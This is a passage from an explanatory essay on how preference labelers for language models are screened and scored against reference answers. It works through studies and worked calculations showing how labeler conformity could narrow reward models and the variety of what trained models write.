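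In a review, Lehmann calls the evidence for these payment schemes "sparse and generally weak" and advises against using them in science, policy or business for now. Some of the experiments reviewed do suggest that the schemes can increase effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. Before guessing, people could do an extra chore to draw a marble from the real box. Those whose pay depended on others' choices did the chore more often than those on flat pay, but less often than those whose pay depended on the right answer.

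Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting questions to 1,284 people. Some earned more the closer they came to the predictions of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. This group was more accurate than people on flat pay, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on what really happened. They were openly trying to predict a reference answer, and had good reason to think it would be better than their own first guess. A labeler who trusts an expert key in the same way may work just as hard to find the right answer, but the experiment can't show what she would do when she was sure the expert was wrong.

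## Preference labelers for language models

Companies that train language models have mostly checked preference labelers with simpler methods than the truth serum. Researchers compare a labeler's choices with their own, keep the labelers who agree with them often enough, and explain some of the disagreements. OpenAI described this process in unusual detail between 2019 and 2022. Its accounts show how labelers could learn the researchers' preferences, but not how many labels changed as a result, because it reported no comparison with labelers who got no feedback.

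### What OpenAI's labelers saw

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the earliest project, for which the labeling company Scale supplied the workers. Scale built its benchmark questions from items on which several trusted labelers agreed. These questions tested agreement with a consensus, though a worker would assume they had right answers. In an early version of the task, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers found it hard to judge labelers' performance from these ratings, which also drifted as labelers got used to the model's changing output.

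OpenAI supervised its next group of labelers more closely. They compared pairs of summaries, mostly of posts from the website Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the process:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labelers, and wrote instructions.
2. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
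3. In the main work, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post. Then they marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to calculate agreement between labelers, and could show workers where they had disagreed.
5. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons to see how well each labeler matched them. They kept good labelers throughout the project and fired the lowest performers.

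Labelers earned an hourly wage, so a miss didn't reduce their pay, but a run of misses could get them dismissed. They received feedback on individual comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues don't mention a running score. Labelers could also discuss hard cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers gave labelers a list of six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. They told labelers that there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another, and that making these trade-offs was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Labelers were therefore openly expected to learn the researchers' priorities from the feedback.

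In one published comparison, labelers chose between two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covered most of her worries but said she doubted whether to try on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. A labeler who chose the second and then heard that the researchers preferred the first would learn that the researchers valued coverage over strict accuracy, but would learn nothing new about the post.

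Stiennon and colleagues published these agreement rates, which leave out ties:

| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers, on one set of summaries | 77% |
| Researchers with one another, on the same set | 73% |
| Labelers with researchers, across the training data | 73% |
| Labelers with one another, across the training data | 72% |
| Researchers with one another, after discussing the comparisons | About 95% |

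Labelers matched the researchers more often than the researchers matched one another. This may be due to chance, since the margins of error (2 points for the labelers, 4 for the researchers) overlap. But it could also happen if labelers had learned the researchers' usual preferences. Suppose each researcher makes the group's usual choice 84% of the time. Two researchers will then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of comparisons, while someone who always predicts the usual choice will match a researcher on 84%. Someone who shared the researchers' standards and never made a mistake would also match a researcher on 84%.

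The 95% figure is also ambiguous. Without discussion, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Discussion may have raised agreement because one researcher pointed out a detail the other had missed, or because one simply gave way. A workplace that asks two raters to settle their differences and keeps only the agreed answer can't tell which happened either.

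The researchers watched for drift. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one of their early models and summaries written by people, and the share of labelers who preferred one kind to the other stayed roughly constant. This makes a large shift in the group's taste during the main work less likely. However, the check would miss changes that canceled out and anything labelers had already learned in training.

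### A cutoff at 75%

Two years later OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that they tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. They set a "soft" cutoff of 75% for each. They also graded applicants' replies to delicate requests and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

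The cutoff was high enough that a typical OpenAI researcher would have just missed it if the comparisons had been as hard as those in the summarization project, where researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The screened labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group who had not gone through the screening agreed on 77.3%. If the selection and feedback had made labelers conform strongly, we would expect the screened group to agree more often. This is only modest evidence against conformity, because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups and the comparison was not designed to test for it.

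OpenAI also changed its guideline for labelers during the project. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeler who preferred a very useful answer with one invented fact in the first phase could therefore reject it in the second and be following the guideline both times, even if her own opinion of the answer had not changed.

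### Google's raters

Screening labelers by their agreement with others seems to have become normal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the research, describes agreement with other labelers and with experts as the two standard screening criteria. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) It is harder to establish how much of the results today's labelers see.

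Reporting on Google's contract raters is mostly about their working conditions. Goreja (2025), summarizing an investigation by *WIRED*, writes that these raters score, rewrite and test responses from Gemini and AI Overviews, and that many work for GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. More than 200 contractors lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, and many alleged it was for complaining about pay, job security and conditions.

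Raters may also have to judge answers they don't understand. Android Authority reported in December 2024 that, under a policy change, raters without the relevant expertise would rate an answer anyway and note their lack of knowledge. A rater in that position has little judgment of her own to rely on, so if she could also see an agreement score, she would have good reason to use it as a guide. Neither report is evidence that Google's raters do this.

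### Choosing people and changing them

A company can raise labelers' agreement with its researchers by hiring people who already share the researchers' views or by leading labelers to change their answers. Both methods can produce the same average agreement. Suppose half of the applicants match the researchers on 80% of test comparisons, and the other half, who prefer longer answers, match on 60%. The average is 70%. If the company hires only people who score above 75%, the average rises to 80% without anybody changing an answer. If it hires everyone and shows them their scores, those who prefer longer answers may learn to choose shorter ones, and the average may also rise to 80%.

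The opinion that longer answers are better disappears from the records whether the labelers who hold it leave or keep working but stop recording it. If they left, the company could hire them back. To find out which happened, a company would have to follow the same labelers over time.

OpenAI selected people for agreement and then explained its choices to them. Selection also puts pressure on labelers when it continues after hiring, because those who know that the lowest performers lose their jobs have a reason to match the researchers even if they never see their agreement scores.

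Removing labelers who disagree may help little. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers with poor agreement, their reward model did not become more accurate. Those workers' choices may have contained useful information, or the model may just have benefited from more data. Asking several people raised agreement more reliably. On comparisons with enough shared labels, the most common choice of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labelers.

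According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement in 2022, apart from banning a few who did very poor work. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

### One verse, three jobs

Whether matching the reference is a fault depends on why the company asked for labels. The philosopher Coyne distinguishes three roles that labelers can have: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about something, or exercising authority on behalf of a wider public.

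In a borderline request adapted from one of Coyne's examples, a user asks a chatbot to explain a famous rap verse that contains a slur. Response A quotes the verse in full. Response B gives the same explanation but replaces the slur with asterisks.

If the labeler's job is to extend the designers' judgment, she should choose the response they would choose. For example, if their policy is to quote published art accurately when a user asks about it, she should mark response A as better even if she finds it distasteful. Gold questions and a visible score both help her learn the policy, and the designers can overrule her without considering whether she might be right. Coyne thinks companies have a fairly strong claim to decide style in this way, because the chatbot is theirs and its manner affects their reputation.

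The labeler's answers may instead serve as evidence about a fact, such as whether the explanation names the right event behind the verse. If she knows the song and the answer key is wrong, she helps the company only by contradicting the key. Coyne accepts agreement between labelers as a check on factual questions, because people whose answers depend on the truth should tend to agree. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if they have learned to match one another's answers.

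The company may also want evidence of what the public thinks. Suppose 40% of people would find A offensive, and the company asks a representative panel of 100. If each panelist reports her own reaction, about 40 will say "offensive". If each tries to match the majority, none will, and the company will conclude that nobody is offended. The company could also legitimately ask the panelists to estimate how many people would be offended, and some may be good at it. But those estimates would be predictions of the public's reaction, so it would be wrong to score them against a key written by the company's staff.

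In the third role, the panelists' choice counts because of whom they represent. Suppose the company asks the panel whether its chatbot should be allowed to quote slurs at all, and agrees to follow the answer. A panelist who votes for what she expects the others to choose has not represented anyone, and a score for matching would encourage her to vote that way. Coyne advises against checking such answers with either gold questions or agreement between labelers, and gives the same advice for questions about the public's preferences.

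Few preference labelers could claim this authority today. Coyne argues that they would need to be a random or representative group and the company would have to consent to their decisions. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT labelers for their skill and their agreement with its researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

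Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". But the researchers also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which makes most sense if labelers know things that researchers don't. A Bangladeshi applicant might flag an insult that no researcher in San Francisco recognizes, and get a lower agreement score for it. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat", because one part of the process removes what another part is meant to collect.

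Labelers often can't tell which role they have. OpenAI instructed its labelers to make sure responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whether to apply the company's standard, their community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why labelers agree so little. The vagueness could also make a visible agreement score more influential, because the reference answers would be labelers' best clue to whose standard to apply.

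If the designers themselves want to follow the public's view, labelers who extend the designers' judgment must also consider what the public thinks, and the designers' own reaction to the verse is no longer a suitable answer key. Coyne therefore recommends dividing the work by question. A company could score labelers against its policy on tone and against experts on medication doses, and collect opinions on what is offensive without scoring them.

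### Gold questions with clear answers

To use the remedy Fleisig and colleagues discuss, a company has to find items on which no reasonable person would disagree, and score labelers only on those. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose using the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, ideally after experts have reviewed them. On most of six preference datasets, when the model was in its most confident tenth of pairs, its prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time.

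They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses to nine requests, two of which were gold questions. Getting both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the rest, the same questions included an instruction such as "please select Response 2".

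| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items: passed both | Accuracy on other items: missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good and poor work slightly better. But each person answered only seven other items, so a single mistake changed their accuracy by 14 percentage points, and the difference could easily be chance. Every participant had gold questions and a possible bonus, so the experiment can't show that either made people more careful. The other items had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on borderline ones.

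Gold questions with clear answers give labelers less opportunity to learn the checker's taste, though labelers who try to predict the reference answer will still pass. A reward model learns from earlier labels, so it may assign high confidence to a preference only because earlier labelers shared it. The experts who review its choices need to check for this.

Adding more gold questions doesn't necessarily make labelers much more careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues show mathematically that a labeler who wants to save effort will aim just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 20 gold questions, a labeler who averages 90% will pass about 96% of the time. With 100 questions, luck matters less, so she can let her accuracy slip to 86% and still pass about as often.

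### Asking the same question twice

On close calls, comparing a labeler with an expert reveals very little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler who judges some share of items carefully and answers the rest at random. If a careful labeler has probability p of choosing the first response, and the expert has probability q, they will agree with probability

1/2 + 2 × (share judged carefully) × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

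When labeler and expert are equally likely to prefer the first response, this gives:

| Chance that each prefers the first response | Always careful | Always random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |

In the first row, the expert would have to check about 2,500 items before a gap of two points reached two standard errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, for three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items per labeler. If a labeler does 1,000 comparisons a week, testing her weekly would mean the expert repeating much of her work. A weekly agreement score based on 20 close calls would therefore be mostly noise, and a labeler who changed her standards in response to it would often be reacting to chance.

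Their alternative is to give labelers some items twice and check whether they repeat their choice. A random labeler will do so half the time. A careful labeler who finds 20% of the repeated items a toss-up will give the same answer 90% of the time, whether or not other people agree with her. A labeler who dislikes rhyme can get a perfect score by disliking it both times. Even if she sees this score, she learns nothing from it about what the checker prefers.

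A labeler can pass the test by remembering her earlier answers, always choosing the longer response, or predicting the reference every time. Showing the responses in the opposite order the second time would at least catch people who always choose the one on the left. Careful people also probably waver most on close calls, but the model treats their rate of wavering as unrelated to how closely opinion is divided.

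*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that labelers' inconsistency in two preference datasets was systematic, leaning in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, but it does show that selecting labelers for consistency can change the results about as seriously as one might fear from selecting them for agreement.

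### Labelers who want to change the model

Some preference labelers may care about how the trained model will behave, though research on their incentives usually assumes that they want to save effort or earn more. A labeler who thinks chatbots should refuse more requests might mark every refusal as the better response, including refusals she considers silly, to counteract more permissive colleagues. Her dishonest labels would lower her agreement with others.

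Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They call a training method strategyproof if a labeler can't expect to get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. A weaker version lets her gain at most a small amount. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which covers this work, protecting against such manipulation lowers the quality of the trained model.

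Paying labelers for agreement would discourage this kind of exaggeration, but it would also discourage honest people with unusual opinions. The review mentions the truth serum and output agreement as possible ways to pay for honest preferences. Both have done poorly in experiments, so they are not obviously ready for this use.

### Hidden scores, reasons and a second question

A company can also calculate agreement scores without showing them to labelers. Labelers could still guess at the reference answers, but they couldn't learn them from feedback. The markers of the large American exam in 2017 stayed accurate while experts' answers were hidden among their work, so frequent scores don't seem necessary when training is good. But a labeler who has misread the guideline will keep misreading it, and she can't object to a mistake in the reference answers if she never learns that she lost a point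 because of it.

Explanations avoid that problem, especially if labelers can reply. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which OpenAI had people summarize whole books. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could respond by pointing out anything the second had missed. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether this worked better than a score. Explanations made essay markers more accurate in ETS's experiments, but a good explanation of the checker's taste also makes that taste easier to predict. Explanations are therefore best suited to teaching company policy and correcting factual mistakes.

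For matters of opinion, a company could ask separately for the labeler's own view and for her prediction of other people's. Coyne points out that answering "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is different from giving a personal judgment. If the form has only one box, the labeler has to decide which to give. With two boxes, someone who dislikes rhyme could choose the unrhymed poem for herself and predict that 70% of readers would choose the rhymed one. The company could then score only the prediction.

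The labeler should probably give her own view first, since Deutsch and Gerard's subjects followed the majority much less after writing down their own answers. She would also have to believe that nobody will score it. If she suspects otherwise, she may give the popular answer to both questions, and the second question would then add work without making her first answer more independent. Prelec's truth serum asks for the same two answers, but its scoring rule would make it hard to test the effect of the questions alone. Klie and colleagues note that few researchers have measured the exact effects of common quality checks, and no published trial seems to have tested this pair of questions on preference labelers.

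## What conformity would do to preference data

When labelers predict the reference answer instead of giving their own, they change the preference data, which affects the reward model and, through it, the language model. A worked example shows how much a given amount of conformity would matter at each step. The example uses an assumed amount because nobody seems to have measured conformity among preference labelers.

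### Poems that divide people 70 to 30

Suppose a large group of labelers compares pairs of poems, with the poems in each pair labeled A and B. On every pair, 70% of the labelers privately prefer one poem and 30% prefer the other. The favorite is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half. The poems differ only in style, so neither side is mistaken. The labelers then start seeing how often they match the majority. On each pair, half of those who prefer the less popular poem now choose the more popular one, and the recorded split becomes 85 to 15.

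Two labelers agree if both choose the popular poem or both choose the other one:

before: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

after: 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

A and B are equally popular overall, so chance agreement is 50% in both cases. Kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.49. A manager would probably be pleased with the increase, even though the labelers have learned nothing about poetry and their opinions of the poems haven't changed.

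Real labelers disagree about this much, as de Langis, Walker and colleagues found in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). They had three people compare each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle more than two labelers. Alpha was 0.25, roughly what a 75-to-25 split on every pair would give. (A mixture of easy pairs and close calls could give the same figure.)

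### The reward gap

A reward model gives each response a score, called its reward. Developers commonly fit the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

share who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a more lopsided one. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that fits a recorded split:

reward gap = ln(share who chose A / share who chose B)

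On a pair where A is the popular poem, the honest labels give a gap of ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. The conforming labels give a gap of ln(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73. Conformity roughly doubles the gap, even though the labelers' own preferences haven't changed.

This happens because the formula turns the share of people who prefer a response into a measure of how much better it is. A poem that 85% of people slightly prefer gets a bigger lead than one that 70% strongly prefer. A labeler who switches to A to protect her score therefore makes A look better as well as more popular. More data would not help, since a million labels with the same 85-to-15 split would only estimate the gap of 1.73 more precisely.

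### The model's answers

During training, the developer rewards the language model for responses with high scores but usually also penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the standard form of this objective:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. When there are only two possible answers, the best solution is

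new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.5. Training on the honest labels raises the odds of A to about 5.4 to 1, so the model writes A 84% of the time. Training on the conforming labels raises the odds to about 32 to 1, or 97% of the time. B, the poem that 30% of people prefer, drops from about one answer in six with the honest labels to one in 33 with the conforming ones.

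The same calculation for other penalties gives these shares for the popular poem:

| Penalty strength (β) | Honest labels | Conforming labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the recorded split exactly. Halving β while the labels stay honest raises the popular poem's share to 84%, about as much as conformity does when β stays at 1. When β is close to 0, the penalty is so weak that the other poem almost disappears whether or not the labelers conform, so conformity makes little practical difference. A company that wants varied output therefore has to check its training settings as well as its labelers.

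In real training, a reward model has to fit many different pairs at once, and a language model may never reach the best solution. The percentages therefore illustrate a plausible size of effect and aren't forecasts.

### If the 30% were wrong

In another example, labelers compare pairs of answers to factual questions instead of poems, and one answer in each pair contains a false date. On each pair, 30% of labelers choose the false answer because they didn't check. After seeing their agreement scores, half of them start checking.

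The numbers are the same as for the poems. Agreement rises from 58% to 74.5%, kappa from 0.16 to 0.49, and the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.73. The model gives the right answer 97% of the time instead of 84%. Here these changes are an improvement, but we can't tell this case from the poems by looking at the labels or rewards.

Most projects will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that of every 30 minority labels, 10 are mistakes and 20 are real preferences. If labelers switch half of each group to the majority answer, the data lose 5 mistakes and 10 preferences. This is homogenization, a loss of variety in recorded judgments that exceeds any loss of error. If the feedback instead leads only mistaken labelers to switch, the data lose 10 mistakes and no preferences. Judging the likely damage therefore requires some idea of how many minority labels are mistakes and how many are real preferences.

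### What disagreement contains

Carelessness explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that their 300 participants had to uncover it with the mouse, which showed what they read and for how long. People who disagreed with each other uncovered about as much of the text as people who agreed (57% and 58% of the words). They also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315, and went back and forth between the two responses more often.

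This pattern looks more like difficulty in choosing than haste. Care may still matter, because labelers who agreed were more likely to have reread something. Closely matched responses might also slow all labelers down and divide them, in which case the pattern reflects the pairs more than the labelers. But if many minority labels come from labelers who are torn between two responses, a visible score could have a large effect, since an undecided labeler can easily choose by guessing the reference label.

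Disagreement also follows patterns that random mistakes wouldn't produce. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict each labeler's answers separately, using posts labeled for hate speech or for six emotions. On seven tasks, these models predicted the majority's answer at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels. Their predictions for different labelers also tended to differ on the posts that had divided the real labelers, a pattern the models couldn't have learned if the disagreements were random mistakes.

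In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped labelers who tended to agree with each other. For example, they divided eleven labelers of Nigerian Pidgin posts into three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, models trained on the groups' labels did better overall than models trained on majority labels. The procedure fixes the number of groups in advance, so it can't show that the eleven labelers held three distinct points of view. Still, the groups' labels carried useful information, and labelers who all conformed to one reference would have provided much less of it.

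### Whom the majority leaves out

Some labelers disagree with the majority much more often than others. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) calculated kappa between each labeler and the majority on eight tasks. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 labelers who judged whether a post expressed disgust, and similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether a text was positive or negative.

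On that second task, white labelers had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black labelers 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and some low scores must come from careless work. But if part of the gap reflects real differences in how people read the texts, showing labelers their agreement with the majority would give Black labelers slightly more reason than white labelers to change their answers.

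Majority voting can have the same effect without conformity, because it removes minority answers. Suppose a company asks five honest labelers about each pair of poems and keeps only the majority's choice. The popular poem then wins 84% of the time, almost the same as the 85% recorded after half of the minority switched. The company can avoid this loss by storing all five answers, as Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend, but that doesn't recover answers that labelers never recorded because they conformed.

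### Labels without an opinion behind them

Some minority labels may not be worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that dropping inconsistent labelers can change many majority verdicts about harm. They also looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once, and found one who had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points and judged that the labeler had no real preference in 25 of them and seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot in another 14. If labelers like these start choosing the popular answer, the data lose little besides noise.

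However, removing inconsistent labelers also raised the harm ratings. The more consistent half of labelers rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. In a simulation with five labelers per request, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11.

The measure of consistency also has a weakness, because it depends on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as privacy. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can look less consistent than someone who rates them all at 90. The 13-point difference may partly reflect two sincere styles of judging.

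The mixture of opinion, error and noise probably varies from item to item. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses to open-ended requests. People were almost evenly divided on some items and largely agreed on others. Reward models matched the average human rating less well on items where people disagreed. Part of that drop is expected, because responses that divide people tend to have similar averages, which leaves little difference for a model to predict. Still, the drop means that conformity would change the labels most on the items where reward models are already least reliable.

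### Other reasons for uniform answers

A chatbot may keep writing the same kind of poem for reasons other than conformity among labelers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also measured how similar responses were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, but they did not establish why.

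Later work has weakened some of this evidence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses, but the rest contained many different comparisons and no second large cluster. The paper also found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity because both responses answered the same request. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, which makes it hard to say how much variety is missing.

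Different companies' models have similar habits, which is a reason to doubt that visible scores are the main cause of those habits. If labelers at each company learned to predict their own checkers, the models should take on different habits, unless the checkers had similar tastes. Shared training text, or text copied from other models, would explain the resemblance more directly.

Labelers may also prefer familiar writing without any score to encourage them. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this idea, called typicality bias, on 6,874 pairs of responses that had received the same rating for correctness. Labelers tended to find a response more helpful if a language model that had not yet gone through preference training considered its wording more likely. The proposed formula is

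reward = true quality + α × log of the starting model's probability for the response

where α is the strength of the bias. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the starting model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α equals β, training squares the odds, and the first joke's share rises to 69%. Conformity plays no part in this, and the loss happens even if the reward model fits the labels perfectly.

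There is fairly good evidence that labelers favor familiar text, but this may not all be bias. Conventional wording can be easier to follow, so two equally correct responses may not be equally clear. The analysis also relies on finished labels, so it can't show whether labelers privately like familiar text or habitually choose it to match a checker.

A different problem arises before the labeler makes any choice. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday requests, including some responses selected to express different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models favored secular values over traditional ones and self-expression over economic and physical security, a combination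 that matched only 41% of people's preferences. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people chose from deliberately varied responses while the models wrote freely.

The more important finding for preference data is that when the researchers generated four responses from one model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a response with traditional values. A grieving user who would like a religious reply can't record that preference if all four replies are secular. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and standard training methods then learned people's differing preferences much better. This is stronger evidence of a cause than the studies of finished labels provide, because the researchers changed the candidate responses and measured the result. They used the method to collect Community Alignment,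 a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons.

Some model habits have nothing to do with preference labels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. The same review cites work by Liu, in which a common method of preference training reduced variety but training on example answers preserved it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can leave a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

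Other causes can therefore explain uniform answers without visible scores, but visible scores could make their effects worse. If 60% of labelers privately prefer the more familiar of two jokes and half of the rest switch to match them, the recorded share becomes 80%. If β is 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to tell either joke, the familiar joke's share of its answers then rises from 69% to 94%.

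Better prompts can restore some variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for several responses along with their probabilities increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and Schaeffer and colleagues also raised diversity by changing the prompt. A prompt can bring back the unpopular poem if the model can still write it, but it can't recover the fact that 30% of people preferred it, which a developer would need in order to decide how often to offer it.

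### An experiment that would isolate the score

None of these studies varied whether labelers could see their agreement scores, so they can't show how much of the uniformity comes from visible scores. A suitable study would extend the crowdworker test suggested earlier, which uses rhymed and unrhymed poems, by adding factual questions and examining a model trained on the labels.

All labelers would begin with a session in which nobody scored them. The researchers would then randomly assign them to five groups:

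| Group | What happens to the score | Reference for poems |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | There is none | None |
| Hidden | It counts toward a bonus, but labelers never see it | Prefers rhyme |
| Percentage only | It counts toward the same bonus, and labelers see one number after each batch | Prefers rhyme |
| Item by item | As above, and labelers also see which answers missed | Prefers rhyme |
| Item by item, reversed | As above | Prefers unrhymed verse |

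The hidden group has the same bonus and reference as the two groups below it in the table, so any difference between it and those groups comes from seeing the results. The last two groups repeat the earlier design's comparison of opposite references, which shows whether labelers follow the reference or only read more carefully.

Every group would also judge factual answers. The reference would be correct for most of these, but for one type of question it would always favor the longer answer, even when that answer contained an invented date. The researchers could use those questions to tell whether labelers were judging better or predicting the reference. They would measure all of this on new pairs without feedback, and again in a final unscored session. Because the faulty reference would cost honest labelers money, the researchers should pay everyone the full bonus at the end and explain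 why.

Repeating items in the first session would show whether the scores later replaced labelers' opinions or random choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 15 to 20 items per labeler, with at least 20 others in between. If the labelers who later switched to the reference had mostly contradicted themselves on the repeated items, the scores would have replaced random choices, whereas if they had chosen the same poem both times, the scores would have replaced opinions.

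The two poems in each pair must offer a real choice, so the researchers should ask for varied poems when generating the pairs. Community Alignment could supply other divisive items, because it has more than 2,500 sets of responses that were each labeled by at least ten people. But ten people are too few to measure a split accurately. If the true split is 70 to 30, the standard error with ten people is 14 percentage points. The unscored group would give a better estimate of the split.

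The experiment would need only about 800 people, 160 in each of five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 percentage points in the share of popular choices. This assumes that each labeler judges 100 pairs of poems in the main measurement, and that the share varies between labelers with a standard deviation of 16 points. For a shift of 15 points, the size in the worked example, 18 people per group would be enough.

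In the last stage, the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's labels, using the same pairs and number of labels. They would then train copies of one language model against each reward model, using several penalty strengths and repeating each setup several times because results vary. They would check the copies' factual answers against sources and compare the variety of their poems with that of poems people wrote for the same requests. If the two groups with opposite references led to models that wrote opposite styles of verse, this would suggest that labelers' predictions of the reference had influenced the finished model.
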